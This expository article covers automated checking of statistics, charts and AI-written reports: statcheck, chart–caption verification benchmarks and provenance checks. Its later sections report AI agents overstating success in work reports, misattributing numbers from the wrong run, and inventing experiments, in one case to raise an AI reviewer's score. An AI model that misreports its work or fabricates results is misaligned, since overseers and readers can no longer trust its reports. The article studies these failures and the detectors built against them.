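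The risk of a wrong verdict also depends on how errors are distributed. If each of the four revenue figures had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 million, the standard deviation of the total would be 2 million. The calculated total would then reach 185 about 16% of the time and practically never fall below 150. The same data can therefore be reliable enough for one threshold claim but not for another.

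### Wrong p-values in psychology papers

People make these errors too, and psychologists have counted them in their own journals. Most psychology papers rely on the *p-value*, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, a result is "significant" if its p-value is below .05, so a claim of significance is a threshold statement.

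Papers usually print the p-value beside the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, the two numbers that determine it. The free program statcheck extracts all three, recalculates the p-value and compares it with the printed one. Nuijten (2018), in *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics*, gives the example of a test reported as "t(58) = 1.91, p < .05". The recalculated p-value is .06, so correcting an error of about a hundredth makes the result no longer significant.

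Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran the program on 30,717 articles from eight journals. It found 258,105 p-values in 16,695 of them. They called a mismatch an inconsistency, and a gross inconsistency if the printed and recalculated values were also on different sides of .05. (statcheck's website now uses the term "decision inconsistency".)

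| | Share of p-values | Share of articles with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All inconsistencies | 9.7% | 49.6% |
| Gross inconsistencies | 1.4% | 12.9% |

About six in seven of the inconsistent p-values did not change whether the result was statistically significant. Gross inconsistencies, which did change it, were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as non-significant (0.97%). This could indicate a bias towards findings that support a hypothesis.

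Even a gross inconsistency doesn't prove that a paper's conclusion is wrong. The program can't distinguish a test of the main hypothesis from a minor check, and it can't identify which of the three numbers is wrong. In an example from Nuijten and colleagues, an author types a test statistic of 1.203 instead of 12.03, and the program reports a gross inconsistency even though the p-value and the conclusion drawn from it are both right.

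Etemady and Roettger (2025), in *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics*, looked at the prose in such papers. They found inconsistencies at almost the same rates as in psychology, with 49% of the articles that had readable tests containing at least one and 12% containing a gross one. They then read a sample of the gross cases and could interpret 155 of them. In 132 (85%), the prose agreed with the printed p-value, for instance by claiming a difference between two groups that the recalculated value didn't support. In the other 23, the prose agreed with the recalculated value, so the printed one was probably a typo. The 85% is best read as an upper limit on the share of false conclusions, because in some of those cases the mistake may have been in the test statistic.

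### The dispute over statcheck's accuracy

Schmidt (2016) objected in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* that statcheck can't handle corrected p-values. Researchers who run many tests, or whose data violate a test's assumptions, often have to adjust the p-value upwards. Statcheck marks the adjusted value as inconsistent, but it passes a paper that omits a necessary correction. In one of Schmidt's own papers, it flagged 18 of the 86 tests it read, of which Schmidt counted 4 as real mistakes and 14 as false alarms.

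In *Statcheck response* (2016), the program's developers replied that they had compared it with manual checks and had been open about its shortcomings. They had originally argued that corrections were too rare to matter, since only 0.3% of their articles mentioned "Bonferroni", a common one. *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017) acknowledged that corrections were more common than that, but found that they didn't explain the high error rates. It put the program's overall accuracy at 96.2% to 99.9%, and its sensitivity, the share of real inconsistencies it catches, at 85.3% to 100%.

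Schmidt calculated a sensitivity of only 52% from the study's data. The two sides disagree mainly about which tests to count. According to a reader's comment under Nuijten's article, the program caught 29 inconsistencies and missed 5 among the tests it could read, a sensitivity of 85%. It failed to read another 435 of the 1,120 tests, and if these contained errors at the same rate, it missed about 22 more, which lowers the figure to 52%. The high accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds, because only about 5% of the tests were inconsistent, so a program that flagged nothing would have been right about 95% of the time.

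In *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, Böschen (2024) ran statcheck on 187 short strings of text. The program missed results that departed slightly from the standard reporting style, such as by using a semicolon instead of a comma, and mistook other statistics for chi-square tests. Böschen chose the strings to expose such problems, so they don't show how often the problems occur in real papers, but statcheck detects only about 60% of tests in typical psychology journals, according to its own website.

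These criticisms weaken statcheck's results for individual papers more than they weaken the estimate of how many verdicts are in doubt. When Nuijten and colleagues compared statcheck with a manual check of 49 articles, it marked 7.2% of p-values as inconsistent, against 4.3% in the manual check, mostly because it counts "p = .000" as an error. The rates of gross inconsistencies were nearly equal, at 1.0% and 0.9%, though these came from only eight and ten cases. Statcheck may also help prevent errors. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (Nuijten and Wicherts, 2024) found that both kinds of inconsistency fell faster at two journals that had adopted statcheck than at two similar journals that had not.

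Schmidt also doubted that crossing .05 matters much. An author who rounds .059 down to .05 turns a non-significant result into a significant one, but Schmidt found both values "equally unimpressive" as evidence. The revenue target is similar, since a company that earns 183 has done almost as well as one that earns 186. The error does matter if something depends on the verdict, such as a bonus or a journal's decision to publish.

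A check like statcheck's can only find numbers that are inconsistent with each other. It can't establish whether a number came from the experiment the paper describes, as Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond fabrication*, a study of papers by AI agents.

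## Checking a chart against the text beside it

Statcheck can compare a p-value with its test statistic because psychology papers print both in a fixed format. A chart and the paragraph about it share no such format, so comparing them takes more steps. A program has to find the sentences about the chart, read the values from the chart, turn each sentence into a test of those values, and decide how large a difference to allow. A mistake at any step can hide a real mismatch or raise a false alarm.

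The bars in the faulty revenue chart stand at 40, 44, 74 and 52, but the table has 47 for the third quarter and the text reads "Revenue rose every quarter." A careful person would notice the conflict in seconds, but it has proved hard to write a program that detects it reliably.

### Finding the sentences and reading the chart

The sentence "As Figure 1 shows, revenue rose every quarter" is easy to match to its chart. But the summary on the report's first page may repeat the claim without mentioning a figure, and a program that searches for the word "figure" will miss it. If the program instead collects every sentence about revenue, it will pick up some about other years or divisions and report mismatches that don't exist.

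Language models are good at the simpler part of this job, which is finding each chart and the text around it. In *TVIR*, Ma, Bai and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 collect the figures from research reports, with their captions and surrounding text. In the 90 reports they also annotated by hand, the model missed no figures and invented none. Having this text makes it easy to check a chart against the paragraphs around it, but a claim about the chart may be several pages away.

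If the code that drew the chart is available, a program can run it and record the exact bar heights passed to the plotting library, but these may differ from the heights drawn. Suppose the text gives a value as 47 and the chart shows a bar at 74. The program will detect the conflict if it comes from a value error, where the code contains 74, but will miss it if it comes from a drawing error, where the code contains 47 and the bar is drawn at the wrong height.

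Without the code, a model has to read the values from the picture. It may misjudge the height of an unlabeled bar. If the bar has a label, the model may copy the label and ignore the bar's height, so it again misses any error in how the bar was drawn.

*ChartEval* (Goswami, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) adds a safeguard against misreading. A model describes the chart in a formal chart language, and a program redraws the chart from that description. GPT-5 then compares the two pictures, scores the match from 0 to 10 and suggests corrections. This repeats until the score is above 8 or three rounds have passed. If the model had copied 47 from the label of a bar that reaches 74, the redrawn bar would be visibly too short. A misreading of 47 as 48 would probably go unnoticed, because the two pictures would look almost the same.

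ChartEval's final step compares the recovered chart with a reference chart known to be correct. Its scores for overall correctness correlate with human ratings at 0.69 to 0.89, but its scores for invented content correlate at only 0.40 to 0.60. A newly generated report usually has no reference chart. Goswami and colleagues suggest comparing the recovered values with the source data instead, though all their experiments used reference charts.

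### Tests and tolerances

To check "Revenue rose every quarter" against the chart, a model can test whether each value is larger than the one before. The faulty chart fails this test because 52 is less than 74. But a model might mistakenly compare only the last quarter with the first, and the faulty chart would then pass because 52 is more than 40.

Code written to check a chart's description can test a weaker claim than the description makes. In *ChartFI* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote code to check descriptions of charts. When a description said that points formed a cluster in some region, the code might check only that at least one point was there. Models also dropped detail from claims before testing them. When "significantly increase" became "increases", the check could not detect that the increase was slight.

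The check also needs a limit on how far the text can differ from the chart. Lin and Tang allow a difference of 1% for absolute values and 2 percentage points for percentages. Suppose the chart is right and the model that writes the text misreads third-quarter revenue of $47 million as $48 million. The quarterly figure is 2.1% too high, so the check catches it. The same misreading turns the annual total into $184 million instead of $183 million, which is only 0.5% too high and passes. Applied strictly, the rule would also reject "almost $50 million" as a description of $47 million, because the two differ by 6%, even though the description is fair.

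The allowance for percentages is loose when the percentages are small. Growth of 3% in the text would count as consistent with growth of 1% in the chart. A separate rule requires the direction of a change to match, so the check should still catch a text that reports 1% growth when the chart shows a 1% fall.

### ChartVE and the CHOCOLATE dataset

Research on this problem began with captions. In *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had six systems write captions for charts from two collections, and annotators marked the errors in every sentence. The resulting dataset, CHOCOLATE, has 1,187 captions with 5,323 sentences. About 52% of the sentences and 82% of the captions contained a factual error. GPT-4V and Bard, the strongest models in the study, did no better than the rest, with errors in 81% of their captions, though today's models make far fewer errors.

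Huang and colleagues also trained a small model, ChartVE, on about 595,000 examples to judge whether a chart supports a sentence. The true sentences came from existing captions and from chart questions and answers that a model had rewritten as statements. A program made the false ones by replacing a value with another from the same column of the data, swapping words like "increase" and "decrease", or pairing a chart with another chart's caption.

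For the revenue chart, this method could produce "Third-quarter revenue was $52 million", because 52 is in the column, but not "$48 million". ChartVE's training therefore probably included few wrong values close to the correct one, which are the hardest errors to see in a chart.

ChartVE answers "yes" or "no" to the question of whether the chart supports the sentence, and the score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no":

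*s* = e^(*l*yes) / (e^(*l*yes) + e^(*l*no))

Here *l*yes and *l*no are the model's raw scores for the two words. A caption gets the lowest score of any of its sentences. This is sensible, since an average would let several true sentences make up for a false one.

The scores did not agree well with human judgment. Huang and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. On captions by GPT-4V and Bard, ChartVE reached 0.18, the best result of any method they tried. As evaluators, GPT-4V reached 0.16 and Bard −0.01, so Bard's scores were almost unrelated to human judgment. GPT-4V also gave high scores to captions it had corrected itself, although human reviewers found many remaining errors in them.

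When a model first converted the chart into a table and GPT-4 then corrected the caption against that table, reviewers found about half as many errors as when GPT-4V worked from the chart image.

### Newer models do better without the table

Wang and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion three years later. They compared four ways of checking a description. A model either judged the text against the picture directly or extracted the data from the picture so that code could test the text. They tried each method on both the original description and a list of separate facts taken from it.

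Judging the original description directly was the best method. It found 88% of the errors and had an F1 score of 0.91, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were justified. The method that used both extracted data and separate facts found only 73% of the errors. Faulty test code accounted for a fifth of the four methods' mistakes.

The two studies aren't directly comparable, since one was about correcting captions and the other about checking them. The later test was also small, with 938 checkable points in 16 descriptions. Still, the reversal makes sense, because converting a chart into a table helps a model that can't read pictures well but gives a model that can another chance to make a mistake.

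Wang and colleagues then used the direct method to grade seven models on ChartFI-Bench, a set of 896 complicated charts from research papers, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. The score is the share of statements in a description that are free of errors:

| Model | Statements without errors |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.1% |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 86.4% |
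| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.9% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 81.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73.5% |

The 16 descriptions in the small test had about 59 checkable points each. At that density, GPT-5.4's 5% error rate would mean about three errors per description. Typical mistakes were confusing which colour stood for which category and misreading unlabelled bars, which then led to false statements about trends and maximum values.

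These scores are also limited for evaluating reports because the judge is given only the picture. If a model wrote "Revenue fell in the fourth quarter" based on the faulty revenue chart, it would get full marks.

### How MM-ReportBench grades a report

Lin and Tang go further and compare text, charts and source tables. Their benchmark has 386 tasks based on 185 real business tables from six fields, including finance and healthcare. Thirty-eight of the tables have more than 50,000 cells. For each task, a model must write a report with up to eight charts. A search procedure generated draft reference reports, and annotators chose the best one, corrected it and listed its key findings.

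Two *model judges*, language models that grade another model's output, then score the report. Both are versions of GPT-4o. One grades the text for structure, factual support, novelty and consistency with the charts. The other grades the charts for agreement with the data, expressiveness, appearance and technical correctness.

To check a chart's data, a model extracts the plotted values, and a database query computes what they should be. The chart fails if more than 5% of its points are outside the tolerance. The faulty revenue chart fails because one of its four bars is wrong, which is 25% of its points. A chart of weekly revenue over a year could have two badly wrong points out of 52 and still pass.

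There are two measures of consistency. *Cross-modal reference consistency* (CMRC) looks at each sentence that refers to a chart. The judge checks whether the chart exists and whether the sentence has the right numbers, trend and labels. It gives 1 if everything is right, 0.5 for a minor error and 0 if the chart is missing or the sentence contradicts it. *Narrative alignment* (NRA) looks at each chart and asks whether the text explains it correctly and whether the chart supports the section's argument, again with a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. If *P* sentences refer to charts and the report has *Q* charts, then

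CMRC = 100 × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₚ) / *P*

NRA = 100 × (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*_Q) / *Q*

where each *s* is the score of a sentence and each *t* is the score of a chart. The consistency score is the average of the two and makes up 15% of a report's total.

These rules give an odd result when applied to two reports with the same faulty chart, where one report's text came from the table and is correct, and the other's came from the chart and repeats its error.

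| Correct text | Score | Text that repeats the error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Revenue rose every quarter." | 0 | "Revenue fell in the fourth quarter." | 1 |
| "Third-quarter revenue was $47 million." | 0 | "Third-quarter revenue was $74 million." | 0.5 |
| "The fourth quarter was 30% above the first." | 1 | "The fourth quarter was 30% above the first." | 1 |
| **CMRC** | 33 | | 83 |
| **NRA** | 0 | | 100 |
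| **Consistency score** | 17 | | 92 |

The 0.5 is a guess, because the rules require a number to agree with both the chart and the source table but don't specify the score for one that agrees only with the chart. Even if that score were 0, the second report would get 83. The false claim about the fourth quarter gets full marks because the rule for trends refers only to the chart.

Other parts of the grading should catch the problem. The chart fails the data check in both reports, and the second report also loses points because its text contradicts the table. But the consistency score alone is higher when the error has spread to the text than when it hasn't.

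The checker can also miss a drawing error. If the confidence score for the values extracted from the chart is below 80%, the judge uses the source table and the original chart specification instead. When the error is in the drawing, both of these contain 47, so the check finds no mismatch.

Lin and Tang don't quite follow their own rules, either. In one of their examples, the text gives growth as 20% and the chart shows 5%. They score the sentence 0, as the rules require, but give the chart 0.5 for narrative alignment because the text at least mentions the chart. Under their definition, an explanation that contradicts the chart should get 0.

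### The results and a check of the results table

The best system, DeepSeek-R1 with the ability to run code, scored 68.9 out of 100 overall, compared with 92.3 for reports by human writers. Consistency scores ranged from 52.3 to 69.1 among the 14 systems that could make charts. Stronger models are now available, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing kinds of error.

The hand check of 200 reports found wrong numbers in 38.5% and mismatched charts in 22%. The wrong numbers were often off by a factor of ten or came from the wrong column. A report could have several kinds of error, and Lin and Tang don't give the overlap, so it is unclear how often a wrong chart came with wrong text. That figure is needed to estimate how often errors propagate.

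A reader can check the main results table in the way that statcheck checks p-values, because it prints both the four chart scores and their average. For DeepSeek-R1, the four scores are 85.1, 78.3, 74.2 and 86.5. Their average is 81.0, but the table prints 80.2. Recalculating the top three systems gives:

| System | Chart score, printed | Chart score, recalculated | Overall, printed | Overall, recalculated |
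|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 with code | 80.2 | 81.0 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 79.6 | 80.6 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 79.0 | 66.8 | 67.0 |

The printed average is wrong for all 14 systems with charts, by as much as 1.25 points. It is too low for 13 of them and too high for Claude Opus 4.7. Rounding can't explain differences of that size, and the cause is unknown. The averages for the text scores are correct to within 0.1.

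The ranking barely changes: DeepSeek-R1 stays ahead of Gemini Deep Research, and the only difference further down is that two systems tied at 63.6 are no longer tied. As with most of the p-values that statcheck flags, the numbers are wrong but the conclusion holds. This was partly luck, because several lower-ranked systems were less than half a point apart, and different errors could have reversed their order.

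### Does making charts improve the text?

When Lin and Tang also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write reports without charts, the factual score of its text fell from 57.3 to 49.1. They suggest making a chart may force a model to check its data more carefully. GPT-4o shows a similar gap in the main results, scoring 55.8 with charts and 48.5 with only text.

If that explanation is right, charts could prevent mistakes in the text as well as introduce them. But the factual score is the average of the accuracy of the numbers and the coverage of the reference report's key findings. A model that makes no charts may discuss fewer findings, which would lower its score even if every number in the text were right. Lin and Tang don't report the two measures separately.

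The overall score of 38.2 given to the report without charts can't be right either, because the test's formula gives such a report at most 26.8. The 38.2 may be the text score before weighting. That would require a structure score of 74.4, which is close to the model's usual 76.1.

### One judge or two

In another experiment, a single GPT-4o prompt graded the text and charts together. Its scores were 8 to 12 points higher than those of the two specialised judges, and they correlated less strongly with human experts' ratings (0.72 instead of 0.89). The lower correlation matters more, because raising every score by the same amount would not change how the reports rank.

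Lin and Tang attribute this to a halo effect, in which good text makes a judge overlook bad charts, or the other way around. That is plausible, and it would seriously hinder finding contradictions, because a contradiction often involves one good component and one bad one. However, the specialised judges also had resources that the single prompt apparently lacked, such as database queries and extracted chart data. Some of the improvement may come from these resources rather than from splitting the job.

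Six business analysts scored 100 reports, and their ratings correlated with the automatic ones at 0.94 for factual support and 0.91 for chart data. Lin and Tang list these correlations for every part of the grading except consistency between text and charts. So there is good evidence that their automatic judges can check the text and the charts against the tables, but none that they can detect contradictions between the text and the charts.

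### Models that trust the text over the picture

A judge that sees both the chart and the text can still miss a contradiction between them if it relies on the text to interpret the chart. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that many models rely too much on text. They gave ten vision-language models a picture, a question about it and a short passage that sometimes supported the right answer and sometimes a wrong one. They warned the models that the passage might contain errors.

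They looked at the questions for which a model gave one answer from the picture alone and a different answer from the text alone. The *text preference ratio* shows which answer the model chose when it had both:

text preference ratio = text answers / (text answers + picture answers)

The table shows some results for misleading passages. The document questions included charts and tables.

| Model | Accuracy on documents, picture only | Accuracy with misleading text | Text preference, documents | Text preference, maths problems |
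|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 87.0% | 84.6% | 3% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 73.6% | 18% | 49% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.4% | 38.2% | 52% | 80% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.5% | 57.5% | 37% | 70% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 53.6% | 10.0% | 88% | 84% |

The differences between models are large. Qwen2-VL-7B read documents better than any other model in the table from the image alone, but lost a third of its correct answers when the text was misleading. A model that reads charts well can therefore still be misled by the text beside them.

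Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its text preference only from 16.8% to 14.2%. Larger models were slightly less biased toward text, and the bias was worse when the text came before the image. Deng and colleagues suspect the bias arises because these models learn mostly from text. Additional training on examples with misleading passages reduced the bias.

This bias could affect MM-ReportBench, which uses GPT-4o as its judge. GPT-4o sided with misleading text in 18% of the conflicts on documents and 49% of those on maths problems. The consistency prompt also puts the whole report and each chart's caption before the picture, the order that made the bias worse. After reading "Revenue rose every quarter", the judge may well see a rise that the bars don't show.

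Grading differs from this experiment, though, because a judge is explicitly told to look for conflicts. Deng and colleagues asked models to answer a question, and a model that has to choose one answer may choose the text even if it noticed the conflict. The models are also old, and current ones may have less of this bias. Anyone who uses a model as a judge could test for it by pairing charts that contain known errors with correct text, then counting how many conflicts the model reports.

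### Criteria that don't ask about contradictions

Some AI judges miss contradictions between a chart and its text because their instructions don't include checking for them. In the evaluation by Ma and colleagues, GPT-5.2 receives each figure's image, caption and surrounding text. One of its scores, for figure–context integration, depends on whether the figure relates to the text, fits into the narrative and adds information. A chart of quarterly revenue beside a paragraph on the same subject could meet all of these criteria even if the third bar were wrong.

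Another score measures how well each chart agrees with the sources that the report cites for it, and it often differs from the integration score. Perplexity Deep Research got 63 for integration but only 8 for agreement with sources, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with web search got 53 for integration and 67 for agreement. A reader who looked only at integration would take Perplexity's charts as the better evidence.

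The caption score comes closest to a test for contradictions, since it depends partly on whether the caption describes the figure accurately. It can catch a caption that claims steady growth under a chart that shows a fall, but not the same claim in the paragraph below. Another score counts factual and logical contradictions in the report, but Ma and colleagues treat it as part of the text assessment.

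The visual scores reportedly correlate with human ratings at 0.99. This correlation is based on the average scores of only eight systems, so it shows that the judge can rank systems but not that it can find a particular error. When people compared individual reports, the judge agreed with them on visual quality about 81% of the time.

### Readers whose chart and title disagree

People don't reliably catch mismatches between a chart and its text either. In *Trust and Recall of Information across Varying Degrees of Title-Visualization Misalignment*, Kong, Liu and Karahalios (2019) showed 200 Americans two charts, one about the US military budget and one about Syrian refugees. For half the participants, each chart showed two trends and emphasised one, while the title described the other. For the rest, the chart didn't show the trend described in the title. For example, one title described a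 steady decline in the military budget as a share of the economy, but the chart below it showed the budget rising in constant dollars.

Participants answered factual questions about each chart, so they had to look at it. The chart then disappeared, and they wrote down its main message. In both groups, the message they remembered matched the title more often than the chart. Most also considered the information neutral, often because they thought that a chart shows data and data can't be biased. More people noticed a bias when the chart didn't show the trend in the title, but they were still a minority.

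Kong and colleagues originally planned to use only the milder mismatch. They added the stronger one after most people in a pilot study did not notice that the title and chart disagreed.

These titles were misleading but not false. The defence budget can fall as a share of the economy while it rises in dollars, so a reader who accepted both claims may not have missed an error. A title that contradicts the bars, such as "Revenue rose every quarter" above a bar that drops from 74 to 52, might be easier to spot. *Effects of title wording on memory of trends in line graphs* reports that stronger wording changed how people remembered a trend in some experiments but not in others.

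If the result carries over to generated reports, an error in the text does more harm than the same error in the chart. A reader who sees "Revenue rose every quarter" above the faulty chart will probably still remember the truth. But if the sentence above a correct chart is "Revenue fell in the fourth quarter", the reader will probably remember the mistake, and may feel more certain of it because there was a chart.

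## Tracing the numbers in prose to the code that produced them

Readers can check a sentence about a chart against the chart, but the evidence for a computed result is usually in files they never open. If the report misstates the result of a correct computation, readers can't tell from the page.

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They had AI agents carry out 800 research projects without human help, then compared the reports with the files the agents left behind. One agent studied pruning, which removes some of a neural network's connections so that it takes fewer resources to run. It reported that a network with half its connections removed used about 596 picojoules of energy. Its results file lists 1191.4 for that network, the same as for the unpruned one, so pruning saved no energy in the code's calculation.

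The 596 is half of 1191.4. The agent apparently halved the figure while writing, assuming that the hardware would skip the missing connections. Fei and colleagues call this assumption unstated, although the sentence they quote mentions it in brackets. The assumption may be reasonable for some hardware, but no run tested it.

*Provenance* is the record of which data, code and run produced a reported value. Of the values 1191.4 and 596, only the first has such a record. The agent had written both the report and the results file, and comparing them would have exposed the problem.

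Fei and colleagues used an AI judge with access to all the files, and it found claims that it could not trace to any code or log in 60.5% of the projects. On 50 projects that experts had also labelled, the judge's agreement with them was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model that read only the transcript reached 0.53, which suggests that access to the files matters. The agreement for each kind of failure, including untraceable claims, is unknown, so the 60.5% is a rough figure.

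### What coding agents report about their own work

Coding agents edit and run software for a developer, and usually finish with a short report on what they did. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked such reports in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and agents. They drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each session that had one. After dropping 32 reports that were out of scope or unclear, they had 435.

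One author compared each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another verified the labels. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

By this standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The true share may be higher, because claims the annotators could not settle did not count. It may also differ for other projects, since SWE-chat covers only public projects whose developers agreed to share their logs.

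Yang and colleagues used a separate set of 339 claims to study what kinds of claims go wrong. A user had challenged the agent on each one, and the agent had then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14. |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reported a new version as "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for an older version. |
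| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed, but had sent the change to the wrong place. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent blamed a missing message on a test mode that supposedly never prints it. The user produced output from that mode with the message in it. |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims belong to several categories. In many of these cases, the agent did the work but described it incorrectly. For example, it did add the four items, and the 225 tests did pass.

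These shares cover only the errors that somebody noticed. A user soon finds out that a feature doesn't work, but may never find out that a correct-looking number belongs to a different run. The true share of misattribution is therefore probably higher than 8.3%.

The miscounted list also shows how an error in a report can propagate. The agent had to correct the total both in the conversation and in a file that records the project's state. If the user hadn't asked about the total, a later agent could have read 14 in that file and relied on it.

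Yang and colleagues then built a detector that runs on GPT-6 Astra. It picks out each checkable claim in a report, compares the claim with the records, and looks for the kinds of error listed in the table. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims.

| | Detector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 87.0% | 59.7% |
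| Alarms that were justified | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. The gain is large, but the test doesn't show whether it comes from the list of error types or from going through the report claim by claim. Yang and colleagues also warn that their labels may share some of the detector's errors.

In one false alarm, the detector rejected a report's claim that an installation had created a certain file, because the agent had not looked at the file afterwards. But the file had not existed before the installation, the installation had succeeded, and creating that file is a normal part of it.

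### Experiments that never took place

Agents that write research papers have more chances to make such errors, because a paper makes many more claims than a short work report. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2025) describes a system that starts from a published paper and its code, looks for an improvement, runs experiments and writes a new paper. The system produced 18 papers from three starting points. The researchers picked the paper they considered best from each and compared its text with the code and results.

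Even these three had serious problems. At least two reported findings that were not evident from their figures. At least two described additional experiments that the system had never run, although its instructions explicitly forbade describing experiments it had not run. The invented experiments were in side analyses rather than the main results, so a reader would be less likely to check them.

During development, an AI reviewer would object that a paper needed more ablation studies, which remove one part of a method to see whether it matters. The writing agent often responded by inventing the studies, and the paper's review score went up. Telling the agent not to invent results did not stop it. Giving it a clear, detailed summary of the real results helped more but did not solve the problem. The system also used a program to turn the ablation results directly into tables, which reduced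 copying errors but could not prevent the agent from describing a study that had no real results.

The AI reviewer could not have noticed this, because it read the paper without the results files. Miyai and colleagues saw the same weakness in a second automatic reviewer, which they used for the final scores. For one starting point, it gave the chosen paper 6 out of 10 and others 6.25 and 6.5, although the higher-scoring papers contained more invented numbers and claims.

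The system ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, and newer models seem to invent results less often. Fei and colleagues ran 100 projects with each of eight systems and found invented results in 3 projects for the two best systems and 36 for the worst. They also found that claims that went beyond the agent's own files were about equally common in all eight. They conclude that stronger models are unlikely to remove these claims, because the agents can already compare a report with its files but don't do it.

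### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

*Misattribution* means reporting a real computed value as the result of the wrong experiment, metric or run. Suppose a program correctly calculates that a company's revenue grew by 6.8% in the third quarter and 10.6% in the fourth, but a model writes "Revenue growth was 10.6% in the third quarter."

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wanted to measure how often unsupported numbers are of this kind and how often they have no source at all. They used the public files of *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark that Kim and colleagues released in 2026. Nine agents each wrote fifteen papers following up on recent studies in the computational and physical sciences, for a total of 135 submissions. GPT-6 Astra judged the integrity of each submission before its scientific merit, and only 21 passed the integrity test.

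The judge rarely found outright cheating. Checks for hard-coded results and for borrowed code each failed about 1% of the time. Checks that the paper matched the code failed 52% of the time, and checks that its numbers were traceable failed 38% of the time. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training, but the logs show 320. Another claimed ten repetitions of an experiment that the agent had run nine times.

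These results cast doubt on the prediction that stronger models won't help. Checks that the paper agreed with the code never failed for GPT-6 Astra, but failed 16% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 28% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5. For the six other agents, they failed between 56% and 84% of the time. GPT-6 Astra was partly grading its own work, which could have biased the result. However, when Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions, it also found the fewest faults in those by OpenAI's models. It was more lenient overall, passing 12 of the 30, while the official judge had passed 6.

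The judge's verdicts show which numbers failed but not where they came from, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand, with access to the agents' files.

| Label | Numbers | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | 158 | A results file gives this value for the quantity that the paper describes. |
| Wrong source | 47 | The value is in the files, but only for another experiment, metric or run. |
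| Not found | 6 | Nothing in the files supports the value. |
| Not a claim | 45 | The number is a setting, such as a threshold, or an extraction error. |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were in the agent's files. The sample overrepresented easily traced numbers, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%.

Some of these errors could change a paper's conclusion. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but that was the baseline's result. Another reported a standard deviation as an average error. A third reported the result of a single run as the average of three.

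The labels seem fairly reliable. Two team members independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 94% of them, though the first had revised four labels after a check against the written rules. All four revisions matched the labels the second had already chosen.

It is less certain that four in five unsupported numbers are misattributed rather than invented, because an agent's files can contain so many values that a made-up number will often match one by chance. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this by slightly changing the last digits of 1,351 numbers from the papers, and 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files. So even if the agents had invented every unsupported number, most would probably still have matched a value in the files.

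A match is stronger evidence when the matching entry is a plausible source for the number. The baseline's 0.9992 is plausible, since an agent could easily confuse two methods from the same study. Another paper's "1.57", given as a multiplier, matched only a log line for a step that took 1.57 seconds, which looks more like a coincidence. A failed search doesn't prove that an agent invented a number, because the agent may have computed the value without saving it.

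### A program that looks for the right source

The simplest automatic check searches the agent's files for the reported value. It can't catch misattribution, because a misattributed number is in the files by definition. In the two labelled samples, this search accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, including those with no real source.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also examines what each value in the files stands for. It uses fixed rules and no language model. It collects every number in the paper that has at least two significant digits and a decimal point, percent sign or exponent. It skips whole numbers such as the 47 in "$47 million", because most whole numbers in research papers are counts or years. It reads only the results files and logs in the agent's folder. It ignores the agent's code and notes, because a number the agent wrote in them is not evidence that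 an experiment produced it.

The program first looks for values that round to the number in the paper. An entry of 0.87487 matches a reported 0.8749, and 0.0804 matches 8.04%.

It then compares the words around the number in the paper with the label and file name of each matching entry. If *C* is the set of words in the paper and *E* is the set of words attached to the entry, the score is

score = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|)

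The top line counts the words the two sets share. The union in the bottom line counts every distinct word in either set, so an entry with a long, general label can't score well just by including words on many topics. The score is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no words. The program keeps the best entry's score, which must be at least 0.12.

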